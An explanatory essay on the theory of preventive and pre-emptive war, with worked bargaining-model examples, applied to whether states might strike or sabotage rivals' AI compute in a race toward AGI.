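# When a state attacks a rival whose capabilities are growing at a different rate: timing, strikes on AI compute, and monitoring

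## Preventive attack, pre-emptive attack and shifts in power

Rival states seldom grow at the same speed. One industrialises earlier, arms faster or masters a new technology first, so each side's chances of winning a war change even while they are at peace. Each government must judge whether to fight at all, and whether a war would go better for it now or later. Levy notes in *Preventive War* that historians have found fear of a rising adversary in decisions to go to war over nearly three millennia.

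A state whose rival's capabilities are growing at a different rate from its own has roughly four options. It can attack before the rival rises, wait until the rival is weak, threaten to disable whatever is making the rival strong, or refrain from attack. The choice has come up again in the 2020s because the United States and China are competing to build AI systems that some researchers expect to upset the balance of power.

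### Two reasons to strike first

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes the rival is about to strike. Levy distinguishes the two by the attacker's motive. A pre-emptor would rather avoid war but expects one and wants the advantage of striking first, while a preventer wants war soon because it fears a worse one later. Who fires first doesn't establish which motive the attacker had. On Levy's account, German leaders in 1914 wanted war to block Russia's rise, but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would be blamed.

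Levy is wary of calling a whole war a "preventive war", because wars have several causes and he can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient. He prefers to call prevention a motive or a strategy. The strategy can stop well short of war, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007.

His definition also covers only military force. He lists covert action among the alternatives to it, along with arming, finding allies and reviving the economy. Writers on AI define prevention more broadly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to wreck them, write of "preventive sabotage", and they mean cyberattacks as much as bombing.

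The same proposal shows how loosely people use the two words. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written for general readers, the phrase became "preemptive sabotage", although the rival in the scenario is about to finish an AI system, not to attack anyone. Much writing on AI uses "pre-emptive" in this sense, but the habit is older than the AI debate. In *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, Gray (2007) wrote that pre-emption is uncontroversial because the enemy has already decided on war. The foreword to the monograph says that officials and many analysts had confused it with prevention, which is controversial. A government that calls a preventive strike pre-emptive therefore claims a justification that applies to a different kind of act.

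Some cases are hard to classify. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Such a strike would be preventive, because no attack is imminent, but the state would have as little time to think as one launching a pre-emptive attack.

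### What two states can settle without fighting

Neither definition explains why states fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) framed the problem in a way that most later work has adopted. War destroys lives and property, and both sides know this beforehand. They could in principle avoid the destruction by agreeing at the start to something close to the division of territory or influence that a war would produce. A theory of war therefore has to explain what prevents such an agreement.

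Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, and that each values a share of it at exactly its size. If they fight, A wins with probability p and takes everything, and B wins with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and costs B an amount c_B, whoever wins. War is then worth p − c_A to A, and A will reject any settlement that gives it less. War is worth 1 − p − c_B to B, so B will reject any settlement that leaves A with more than p + c_B. Every division that gives A a share between

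p − c_A and p + c_B

is better for both than war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and its width is c_A + c_B, the total that the two states save by not fighting.

If p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A will therefore accept no less than 0.5, and B will concede no more than 0.7. If they settle on 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, each gets 0.1 more than it would expect from war. Although A is stronger, it has no reason to attack, provided that B concedes the share A would win on average.

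The costs in this set-up are measured relative to the stakes. The same number of deaths gives a large c in a dispute over a minor border and a small c in a war for national survival, so the range narrows as the stakes grow.

Fearon's argument needs three assumptions, none of which he considers especially strong. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two governments estimate it differently. Leaders must not prefer a fifty-fifty chance of all or nothing to a certain half. The thing in dispute must be divisible. He takes most seriously the objection that some things are not divisible, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy, but he answers that states can usually reach an acceptable division by adding money or concessions on other matters.

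Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states fight. One is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to bluff, so neither can rely on what the other says. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not prove its strength without giving away its plans.

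The other answer is the commitment problem, a state's inability to bind itself now not to use the greater power it will have later. No court or police force above states can hold them to their promises. Fearon argues that this inability, rather than unequal growth itself, causes preventive war between rational states. A state that expects to become stronger would promise moderation to avoid being attacked, but once stronger it would have reason to demand more. Whether this leads to war depends on how far and how fast power shifts relative to the losses war would cause.

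Pre-emption is also a commitment problem, but it arises from the advantage of striking first at any given time, whereas the preventive motive requires a change in p over time. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the terms above, suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and only 0.45 if B does, with costs of 0.1 each as before. A can expect 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 from striking first, so it will accept no less. B can expect 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 from striking first, so it will let A have no more than 0.55. There is therefore no bargaining range, even though neither state is growing.

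### How strong a state is, and how fast it is growing

Such a change in each side's chance of winning is a power shift. The side whose relative power is growing is the rising state, and the other is the declining state, even if it is still far ahead.

Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined strength. If A has a strength of 60 and B has 40, p is again 0.6. If A then grows by 10 per cent a year and B by 25 per cent, after five years p has fallen to about 0.44 and the bargaining range has moved from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.34–0.54. Most of the settlements available to A at the start are no longer possible. If the growth rates are swapped, p rises to about 0.74 instead. A therefore has a reason to attack early in the first case and to wait in the second, even though it starts with the same strength in both.

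Growth rates have to be compared, because absolute gaps are misleading. If A grows by 10 per cent in a year, from 60 to 66, and B grows by 12 per cent, from 40 to 44.8, A's lead widens from 20 to 21.2, but its chance of winning falls slightly below 0.6.

| The state is | Growing faster than its rival | Growing more slowly than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger today | Its lead widens. Wait, since any war would be easier later. | Its lead shrinks. Attack soon, if at all, before the advantage is gone. |
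| Weaker today | It is catching up. Buy time and give the rival no reason to attack. | It is falling behind. The odds are bad now and worse later: threaten, sabotage, find allies or settle. |

Most of the theory of preventive war concerns strong states whose lead is shrinking. A weak state that is falling further behind also has a reason to attack now, because its prospects get worse with every year of delay, but it would probably lose. Levy observes that such states rarely choose preventive war, with Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an important exception. Threatening to disable the rival's projects may suit them better, because a state can do that kind of damage without being able to win a war. The TIME article predicts such a threat from Russia, which it gives little chance of building the most advanced AI first.

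None of the four positions is by itself a reason to fight, because each may still allow a settlement that both sides prefer to war. A state's position affects when a war would go best for it. It is also not always clear which position a state is in. Levy points out that power has several dimensions and that states have feared different ones. Germany in 1914 worried about the army Russia would have by 1917, while Japan in 1941 worried about its own shortage of resources and American economic power. Allies also matter, since German military leaders in 1914 were confident that for years to come they could beat Russia if it fought alone, but they feared a war against Russia and France together.

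A window of vulnerability is a period in which attacking a state would do less harm to the attacker, or be more likely to succeed, than before or after. For the attacker, the same period is a window of opportunity. A weak state that is growing fast is in such a window until it catches up. The response window is the time between the detection of a rival's advance and the last moment when a response can still prevent its effect. Nobody can predict the date of a sudden breakthrough, so analysts use a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, the chance that a rival still has no breakthrough after five years is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent.

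### Why AI made the question current again

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and Kreps and colleagues let each contributor to their collection choose one, though they found that most definitions also require some degree of autonomy. Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all such tasks. Developers train and run these systems on compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to power them.

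Compute gives an attacker a target. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney summarises Hendrycks and his co-authors as forecasting that countries will launch cyberattacks on foreign AI data centres, or even physically strike the compute and energy infrastructure behind frontier training, to keep a rival from reaching superintelligence. They think this would lead to a deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

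A state might want such a strike because it fears that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep that position. In the bargaining model, p then approaches 1 and the winner's costs approach zero. If p is 0.95 and A's costs are 0.02, A will accept no less than 0.93. This leaves B with at most 0.07, when it could have had between 0.3 and 0.5 in the earlier example.

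AI might also make a state's growth depend on its strength. The TIME article suggests that powerful AI could automate AI research itself and so give its first owner an expanding lead. In the table above, a weaker state can grow faster than its rival and hope to catch up. If being ahead in AI makes a country improve faster, the weaker state has less hope of catching up, and a gap that is small today may only widen.

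Whether any of this would happen is far from settled. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider it unclear whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, since its owner would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, contends that AGI will not provide a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against one. In his older model, if A would lose more from nuclear retaliation than everything it could win, c_A is greater than 1, and p − c_A is below zero even when A is certain of victory on the battlefield. A would then prefer any settlement to war, including one that gave it nothing. On this view, AI can change p greatly without letting any state dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival.

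*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that a state must still turn any AGI it builds into wealth, power and influence, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable.

Karl Mueller, however, argues in the same collection as Fearon that fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack even if such a strike were not technically feasible. Analysts disagree about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme of opinion, and work by Burdette and others at the low extreme. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, provides a framework of the variables that raise or lower the risk.

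It is also unclear who would attack whom. Patell and Guest think there is some chance that the United States acquires powerful AI well before anyone else, and they worry about its rivals striking first. In August 2026, CNAS looked at the reverse case and urged American policymakers to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

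## The case for attacking before a rival grows stronger

A declining state can have a reason to attack even if it is sure that its rival will never attack it. Fearon argues that it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. He illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to bargain hard with the United States, which relied on imports, even though it would not have invaded. Such a war can happen even when both sides agree about who is stronger, how fast that is changing and what each of them wants.

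*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies this argument to the years before one state develops superintelligence. Its author thinks the commitment problem increases the danger more than bluffing does. The essay uses "pre-emptive war" to mean preventive war.

### Why the rising state cannot buy peace

To explain preventive war, Fearon extends the single-round bargaining model described earlier to a dispute that recurs. Suppose A is rising, B is declining, and each year they divide a prize worth 1. Each year A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. A would win with probability p1 this year and with a higher probability p2 in any later year. A war reduces B's payoff once, by an amount c.

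Both states value next year's prize less than this year's. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit received next year. A prize of 1 every year forever is worth 1/(1 − δ) today, or 10 if δ is 0.9.

It is easiest to begin with next year, when A has already grown. If B fights then, it can expect (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c. A has no reason to leave B with more than that, so from next year on it will demand

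x2 = p2 + (1 − δ)c.

B keeps 1 − x2 a year, which is worth exactly as much to it as fighting.

This year A wants to avoid an attack, and the most it can hand over at once is the entire prize. If B accepts, it gets 1 now and 1 − x2 in each later year, so it attacks only if

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ(1 − x2)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and inserting the value of x2 gives

1 − p1 − (1 − δ)c > 1 − δp2 − δ(1 − δ)c,

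which simplifies to Fearon's condition:

δp2 − p1 > (1 − δ)²c.

Take δ = 0.9, p1 = 0.4 and c = 4, so war costs B four years' worth of the prize. The right-hand side is 0.04, and B attacks if p2 is above about 0.49. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise to 0.55. A war now is worth 6 − 4 = 2 to B. If B waits, A will demand 0.55 + 0.4 = 0.95 of the prize from next year. B would get 1 this year and 0.05 a year afterwards, worth 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 in all. B therefore does better to attack, even though A has offered it the whole prize this year.

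A better bargain exists. One fifth of the prize every year forever is also worth 2 to B, and A would much rather concede a fifth than fight. But next year A could cut B's share to 0.05 without provoking a war, and B knows this. Fearon points out that B cannot make a binding commitment either. If B could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting 0.05, A would have to offer more, and B would not need to attack now. But when next year comes, B would gain nothing by fighting.

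A slightly higher cost of war removes the reason to attack. With c = 5, the formula puts the threshold at p2 = 0.5, but at that point A already demands p2 + 0.5 = 1, the entire prize, and cannot demand more. If B accepts, it gets 1 this year and nothing later. A war now is worth 6 − 5 = 1 to B, so B never strictly prefers to attack, even if A is about to become unbeatable. A declining state that can have the whole prize this year will attack only if war is worth more to it than that one year, however much its rival grows. For a state that expects nuclear retaliation, the cost of war may be well above the level at which attacking stops being worthwhile.

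Fearon sees the same problem in 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger the Austro-Hungarian Empire from within. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Austria was too weak to object. Fearon does not think this alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria act against Serbia. But the fear of Russian growth made them more willing to risk war.

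### Sudden shifts and slow ones

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) generalizes Fearon's case of a single jump in power to any two parties who divide a stream of benefits, cannot bind themselves to future divisions, and can use force to secure a share, though doing so destroys some of the benefits. A faction planning a coup and a state considering a preventive war are both in this position.

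Let M_A and M_B be what each side can expect from fighting now, M_A′ what A can expect from fighting next year, and T the value of the whole stream. Peace breaks down if

δM_A′ − M_A > T − (M_A + M_B).

The left-hand side is the growth in what A can get by force, and the right-hand side is what A and B would save by not fighting. A cannot credibly promise B any part of M_A′, because A could fight for that amount next year, so the faster A grows, the less it can credibly offer B.

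Powell usually measures the cost of war as the fraction d of the benefits that fighting destroys. With d = 0.1, δ = 0.9 and p1 = 0.4, A can expect 3.6 from a war now and B 5.4, out of a total of 10. War would destroy the remaining 1. Next year a war will be worth 9 × p2 to A, or 8.1 × p2 at today's values. Peace therefore breaks down if 8.1 × p2 − 3.6 is greater than 1, which means p2 is above about 0.57. If both states are very patient, a rise from p1 to p2 of d/(1 − d), or about 11 percentage points, is enough.

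This is a harder test than Fearon's, because Fearon assumes the rising state dictates terms every year. Suppose that in the earlier example A would also lose 4 by fighting, and that B could dictate terms from next year on. With p2 at 0.55, war would be worth 5.5 − 4 = 1.5 to A, so B could satisfy A with 0.15 of the prize a year. B would keep the rest and have no reason to attack. The case for attacking is therefore much weaker for a state that expects to keep some bargaining power after the shift.

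Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, showed that a slow shift in power can also cause war if it goes on long enough, because the rising state can wait. Powell's formula makes slow growth look harmless because it compares only one year with the next. Suppose that δ is 0.99, so that the stream is worth 100, and that war again destroys a tenth of it. A starts with a 40 per cent chance of winning and gains two percentage points a year. Over one year, the value of what A can obtain by force grows by about 1.4, far less than the 10 that peace saves. But in eight years A's chance will be 56 per cent, and a war at that date is worth 46.5 to it today. A will not settle for less than it can get by waiting, so B can hope for at most 53.5 from lasting peace, which is less than the 54 it can expect from a war now.

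Krainin also found that war may begin only after the shift is under way. If A in this example gained just half a point in the first year and sped up later, B would do slightly better by accepting the whole prize for that year and fighting afterwards. A declining state that doesn't attack when its rival starts to rise may therefore still attack later.

Powell argues that a state may have a motive to attack even when power is not shifting. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may prefer one war to paying for ever. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried in a letter to his secretary of state that the indefinite cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. For very patient states, the danger arises when war would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two sides spend on guarding against each other. If they spend 15 per cent and a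 war would destroy 10 per cent, at least one of them would rather fight.

### Holding back from a first strike

An advantage in striking first can have the same effect as a rival's growth. In the earlier example, A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. If A negotiates, B can strike first, and A's chance of winning falls by 30 percentage points even though neither army has changed. Powell treats this as a power shift. Under his condition, two patient states with these odds will fight unless war would destroy at least 23 per cent of the prize.

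Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, call such a shift in power essentially instantaneous. Speed matters because it leaves no time to negotiate during the shift. If power shifts gradually enough, the rising state can take its gains in steps too small to fight over. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, finds that moving from an extreme advantage for the defender to an extreme advantage for the attacker changes the game's only outcome from peace to war.

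However, Leventoğlu and Slantchev deny that a large and rapid shift is sufficient for war. They model war as a series of battles, each of which uses up some of both sides' resources and may make one of them collapse. A state could deter a surprise attack by threatening a long and ruinous war, but the attacker knows that the victim would want to settle as soon as possible after the attack. As the fighting goes on, there is less left to win, and threats to continue can become credible enough to support a peace. By then both states may be worse off than if they had given up the entire prize at the outset. On this view, anyone who blames a war on a power shift also has to explain why the two states could not deter each other.

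Fearon himself doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. In 1914 European leaders believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. A technology that only reduces an attacker's losses narrows the bargaining range without creating a commitment problem. One that makes both total victory and total defeat more likely could make states more cautious if they care most about survival.

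### Weapons that could arrive in any year

In all these models, both states know when power will shift. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) replaces the fixed date with a yearly hazard rate, λ, at which A acquires a new weapon that B, the declining state, already has.

Let q1 be B's chance of winning while it alone has the weapon and q2 its chance once both do. War costs the two states c_A and c_B in every year after it starts, and not just once as in Fearon's model. B attacks if

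q1 − c_B + [δλ/(1 − δ)] × (q1 − q2 − c_A − c_B) > 1.

The right-hand side is the whole prize, which is the most A can concede each year until it has the weapon. If B's expected loss of strength, q1 − q2, is smaller than the two states' combined costs of war, B will not attack even if A is certain to succeed next year. Otherwise, a higher hazard rate makes war more likely.

Suppose that B's chance of winning would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, that war lowers each side's yearly payoff by 0.05, and that δ is 0.9. B then attacks if 0.75 + 1.8λ > 1, which means that λ, the yearly chance of a breakthrough, is above about 14 per cent. If the chance is 5 per cent, B does better to wait and collect A's concessions.

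The hazard rate λ usually rises as a programme makes progress, so B may plan to attack later. If λ is 5 per cent in the first year, 10 per cent in the second and 15 per cent in the third, B waits for two years and attacks at the start of the third. By then there is a 14.5 per cent chance that A already has the weapon. A can improve its odds by hiding its progress, because B may never see a reason to attack if it cannot tell when A is close to success.

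Bas and Coe think this may help to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before its first nuclear test in 1949. American intelligence expected a test most likely by 1953 and thought one unlikely even by 1951, so Washington may have believed it could put off the decision. Bas and Coe concede that they cannot tell from their model whether this mattered, since military and moral objections to a war may have been enough to rule it out.

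Bas and Coe use the Musket Wars in New Zealand as an example of preventive war. In the early nineteenth century, northern Māori tribes obtained muskets from European traders and attacked tribes that had none. The wars lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter. According to Bas and Coe, the northern tribes expected their neighbours to get muskets soon and used their advantage while it lasted. The timing fits this explanation, but muskets also made conquest easier. A tribe that wanted land and captives would have had a reason to attack even if it had expected to keep its monopoly on muskets, so the case is only weak evidence for the preventive motive.

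War can also break out before either side has the new weapon. B may think that A will probably get it first, or that whichever state gets it first will attack the other to keep its monopoly. Bas and Coe cite the Six-Day War of 1967, which began before Israel or Egypt had a deliverable nuclear weapon, though they note that historians dispute how much Israel's nuclear programme contributed to the war.

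This motive is strong only if states can predict what the technology will do. Israel and Egypt could predict the effects of nuclear weapons because they had seen other countries acquire them. When a new technology's effects are unknown, governments should expect it to change the balance of power only a little, because most inventions have only a small effect, so the case for an early attack is weak. No state has yet seen another acquire AGI, so this reasoning favours waiting unless a government is already convinced that AGI would decide a war.

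### What has to be true for an attack to pay

In Fearon's model, the declining state knows p1, p2 and when the change will happen. In Bas and Coe's, it knows that its rival has a programme but knows only the odds that the programme will succeed, so it will sometimes attack a rival that would have failed and sometimes hold back just before one succeeds. In Debs and Monteiro's, it can't be sure the programme exists, so it may go to war over one that doesn't. Some shifts may also happen too fast for a state to respond, even if it sees them.

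An attack also has to stop the shift in power. In Fearon's model it does by definition, because the winner keeps the whole prize forever. But a rival that survives can start growing again, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev point out that 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of a total military victory.

The worked example shows how much this matters. With p2 at 0.55, B got 2 from attacking and 1.45 from waiting. Suppose instead that victory kept A down for only five years, after which A took 0.95 of the prize as before, and that defeat still left B with nothing. B would win 4.4 with probability 0.6 and lose 4 from the war either way, so attacking would leave it worse off. Attacking would be worthwhile only if victory held A back for at least 23 years. A raid with much smaller losses than a war could be worthwhile with a shorter delay, and Bas and Coe allow that a state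 might prefer limited attacks of this kind, though it might have to repeat them.

Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2019), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, model wars that the loser survives, so a second war may follow. In their model, a war changes each side's military strength and its political power, meaning its share of resources in peacetime. They find that the risk of war depends mainly on the mismatch between military strength and political power. A state with 70 per cent of the military strength but 40 per cent of the resources has a lot to gain from fighting, while one with 70 per cent of both has little. A preventive attack that weakened the rival militarily but cut its share of resources even more could therefore lead to another war.

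The models described so far treat each state as a single decision-maker, but leaders may have their own reasons for attacking. Powell shows that a ruling faction may go to war even when the state as a whole would do better to settle, if winning makes the faction more likely to stay in power. The faction would prefer a larger share of a smaller national income. A government in that position could publicly argue for preventive war even when the numbers did not support it.

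The rising state may also be able to remove the reason for an attack. Fearon notes that it can gain by limiting its growth or handing over some sources of its strength. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. In the example, A could hold its chance of winning at 0.48 instead of letting it rise to 0.55. B would then accept a settlement worth 2, leaving A with 8. If war also cost A 4, its expected payoff from fighting would be zero.

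Bas and Coe assume that no such remedy is available. They argue that the declining state could not build enough conventional arms to offset a weapon that greatly changes the balance of power. They also argue that transfers of territory would fail, because the rival would still be developing the weapon and the declining state would soon ask for more. They exclude arms control on the ground that neither side could monitor the other well enough to prevent cheating. That fairly describes how little the United States knew about the Soviet programme in the 1940s. But if B can follow A's progress closely enough to know when to attack, it may also be able to see A break a limit while there is still time to respond. The threat of an attack could then hold A to the agreement without B having to carry it out.

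## The case for waiting until the rival is weak

A state that is already stronger than its rival and also growing faster has a reason to wait, unlike the states discussed so far, which were losing ground. Its chance of winning rises every year, so if it wants what the rival has, it can let the gap widen and attack when victory is nearly certain.

Waiting also has drawbacks. The state goes without the prize in the meantime, and it may lose its opportunity if the rival finds an ally, builds a deterrent or repairs the weakness that the state meant to exploit. In choosing when to attack, the state has to weigh its improving odds against these drawbacks.

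### Calculating the best date

This illustrative example comes from no published model. Let A be the stronger state, B its rival and r the ratio of A's strength to B's. The ratio starts at 1.5 and grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.5 a year, which multiplies it by about 1.65 every year. A's chance of winning is p = r/(1 + r), so it is 0.6 at the start. The prize is worth 1, and A loses 0.5 by fighting, whether or not it wins. An attack today is therefore worth 0.1 to A.

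Let k be the discount rate plus the hazard rate at which A loses the chance to attack. An attack after t years is worth

(p − 0.5)e^(−kt)

today. If A waits a little longer, its chance of winning grows at the rate p′, but it loses a fraction k of what the attack is worth. It should wait while the gain is larger than the loss and attack when

p′ = k(p − 0.5).

Here p′ equals 0.5p(1 − p), which gets smaller as p approaches 1, because a state that is almost certain to win has little left to gain. With k = 0.1, the condition becomes 5p² − 4p − 0.5 = 0. Its positive solution is p ≈ 0.91, at which point A is about ten times as strong as B.

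| k | Best date to attack | A's chance of winning by then | Value today of planning to attack then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | in 3.8 years | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | in 2.5 years | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | in about 1 year | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 or more | now | 0.60 | 0.10 |

A k of 0.5 could come from a discount rate of 0.05 and a hazard rate of 0.45. That hazard rate means a 36 per cent chance of losing the opportunity within a year. Waiting nearly triples A's expected payoff when k is 0.1, but adds less than a third when k is 0.5.

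Slower growth does not necessarily make the best date for an attack earlier. If r grew at only 0.1 a year and k was also 0.1, A should attack once its chance of winning reached 0.71, but that would take 4.8 years. A should attack sooner if war would do it less damage. If the damage to A were 0.2 instead of 0.5, with the original growth rate and k = 0.1, the best date would be 2.6 years away. If the damage were 1 or more, attacking would not be worthwhile at any date.

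These figures are based on smooth growth, and sudden jumps would change the timing. They also depend on two doubtful assumptions, that B does nothing while A waits and that A can profit from B's weakness only by fighting.

### Waiting for an easy target

*Easy targets and the timing of conflict* (Bester and Konrad, 2003) models two rulers who can stay at peace forever or fight a single war. Each ruler's territory yields a random amount of revenue in every period, and the rulers can neither save nor borrow. Both rulers know each other's revenue, and either can start a war. If one does, each decides how much of their current revenue to spend on fighting. In the basic version, the ruler who spends more is certain to win and keeps both territories permanently.

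To be sure of winning, the richer ruler has to match everything the poorer one could spend, so conquest costs as much as the poorer ruler's revenue. The richer ruler attacks if that cost is below a certain threshold. Otherwise both keep the peace until one ruler's revenue falls low enough. Bester and Konrad point out that this reverses power transition theory, in which war is most likely when a weaker state is catching up with a stronger one.

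The threshold can be very high. Let Z be the value of ruling both territories from the next period on. Conquest gives the richer ruler Z minus the poorer ruler's revenue, while peace gives it at most Z/2, because both rulers have the same prospects. The richer ruler will therefore attack whenever the poorer one's revenue is below Z/2. If each territory yields 1 per period on average and the interest rate is 12 per cent per period, Z is about 14.9, so the richer ruler would attack at once unless the poorer one had more than seven times the average revenue.

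Long delays are likely only if revenue varies enormously or states discount the future heavily. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, a period would have to last about ten years for a rival with average revenue to feel safe. Bester and Konrad do have long wars in mind, and they allow a period to be any length.

In another version, higher spending improves the odds of winning but does not guarantee victory. A ruler's chance of winning is its share of the two rulers' total spending, much like p in the example above. Revenue is 0.8, 1 or 1.2 with equal probability, and the interest rate is again 12 per cent. A ruler with 1.2 who faces one with 0.8 can expect 8.93 from war and 8.08 from peace, so it attacks. If both have 0.8, each can expect 7.44 from war and 7.68 from peace, so neither attacks. Poverty alone therefore does not make a ruler an easy target, because its rival may be just as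 poor.

Bester and Konrad also list a ruler with 1.2 facing one with 1 as a case of peace. But their own formula makes war worth 8.12 to the richer ruler, slightly more than peace. After this correction, the rulers delay war only while they are exactly equal.

The model gives limited support for an attack by a state that is steadily pulling ahead. In the model, strength fluctuates around a constant average, and a ruler attacks a weak rival because the weakness may not last. A state that expects its rival to be even weaker next year does not have that reason to attack now.

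Butler (2000), in *Superpower Dispute Initiation*, also treats starting a dispute as a problem of timing. In his models, disputes become more likely when the negotiating advantage shifts towards one side, when either side places little value on the status quo, and when either is impatient. He found support for all three in the behaviour of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. But the two states never fought each other directly, so his evidence concerns the timing of lesser disputes, not of war.

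### Saving a surprise for when it matters

Some means of attack, such as a cracked code, a double agent or a new weapon, may also work only once, because using them reveals them. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, asked when a state should risk such a resource and when it should save it for something more important. He warned that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents when the stakes are large. He also thought that better technology for observing a rival might create more opportunities for surprise and deception.

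Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted this model to capabilities that exploit a flaw in a rival's computers. The sabotage of AI projects that Hendrycks and his co-authors envisage would depend partly on capabilities of this kind. Axelrod and Iliev describe a capability by two probabilities:

- Stealth, S, is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
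- Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker does not use it now.

The attacker knows what is at stake today but only how likely various stakes are in future. It therefore chooses a threshold and uses the capability whenever the stakes reach it. Let q be the chance that they do so in a given year, G the average stakes when they do, and w the value today of one unit next year. The capability is then worth

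V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, P is 1, and S is 0.5. The attacker does best by waiting for a 4 or higher. Then q is 0.5 and G is 5, so V is 2.5/0.325, or about 7.7. V would be 6.4 if the attacker used the capability every year, and 5.7 if it waited for a 6.

If persistence is only 0.1 and stealth is 0.05, the attacker should use the capability at once, however low the stakes. High stealth also favors acting early, because the attacker risks less by doing so. With persistence at 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The attacker has more reason to wait when very high stakes are possible but rare. If the die paid 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, an attacker with the original persistence and stealth should wait for one of the top two payoffs instead of the top three.

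Persistence measures the same kind of risk as the hazard rate in the first example. A persistence of 0.64 a year corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.45, and with a discount rate of 0.05, k is 0.5. A state whose plan of attack depends on such a capability should therefore strike after about a year, even though its general strength is still growing fast.

Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that persistence can be much higher. Over three years, others independently found only about 3 to 5 per cent of the hundreds of flaws that researchers had discovered in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. That evidence is more than a decade old, and better automated searches for flaws would lower persistence. An attack that needs several flaws at once is also more likely to become unusable. If four flaws each have an independent 90 per cent chance of surviving the year, the chance that all four survive is only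 66 per cent.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, used four previously unknown flaws, so Axelrod and Iliev infer that its persistence (the chance that it would still work later if left unused) was low. Its designers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months, and delaying Iran was worth more before it could build a nuclear weapon than afterwards. All three considerations favoured using the worm as soon as possible, which is apparently what happened.

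Iran's later attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly. A capability that is so easily detected is normally one to save for later use. Axelrod and Iliev argue that Iran attacked anyway because the stakes were high, since it presumably felt it had to show that it was not passive. But they infer the stakes partly from the decision to attack, so their model could account for almost any timing, and neither case is a strong test of it.

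### Why a weak rival might not simply give in

A does not have to fight a weak rival if it can threaten that rival into giving way. After 3.8 years in the first example, B has a 9 per cent chance of winning. If war reduced B's payoff by 0.5, as it does A's, B would rather hand over the entire prize than fight. A could get 1 by threatening and only 0.41 by attacking. As in the bargaining model, better odds let A demand more, but they do not explain why it would attack.

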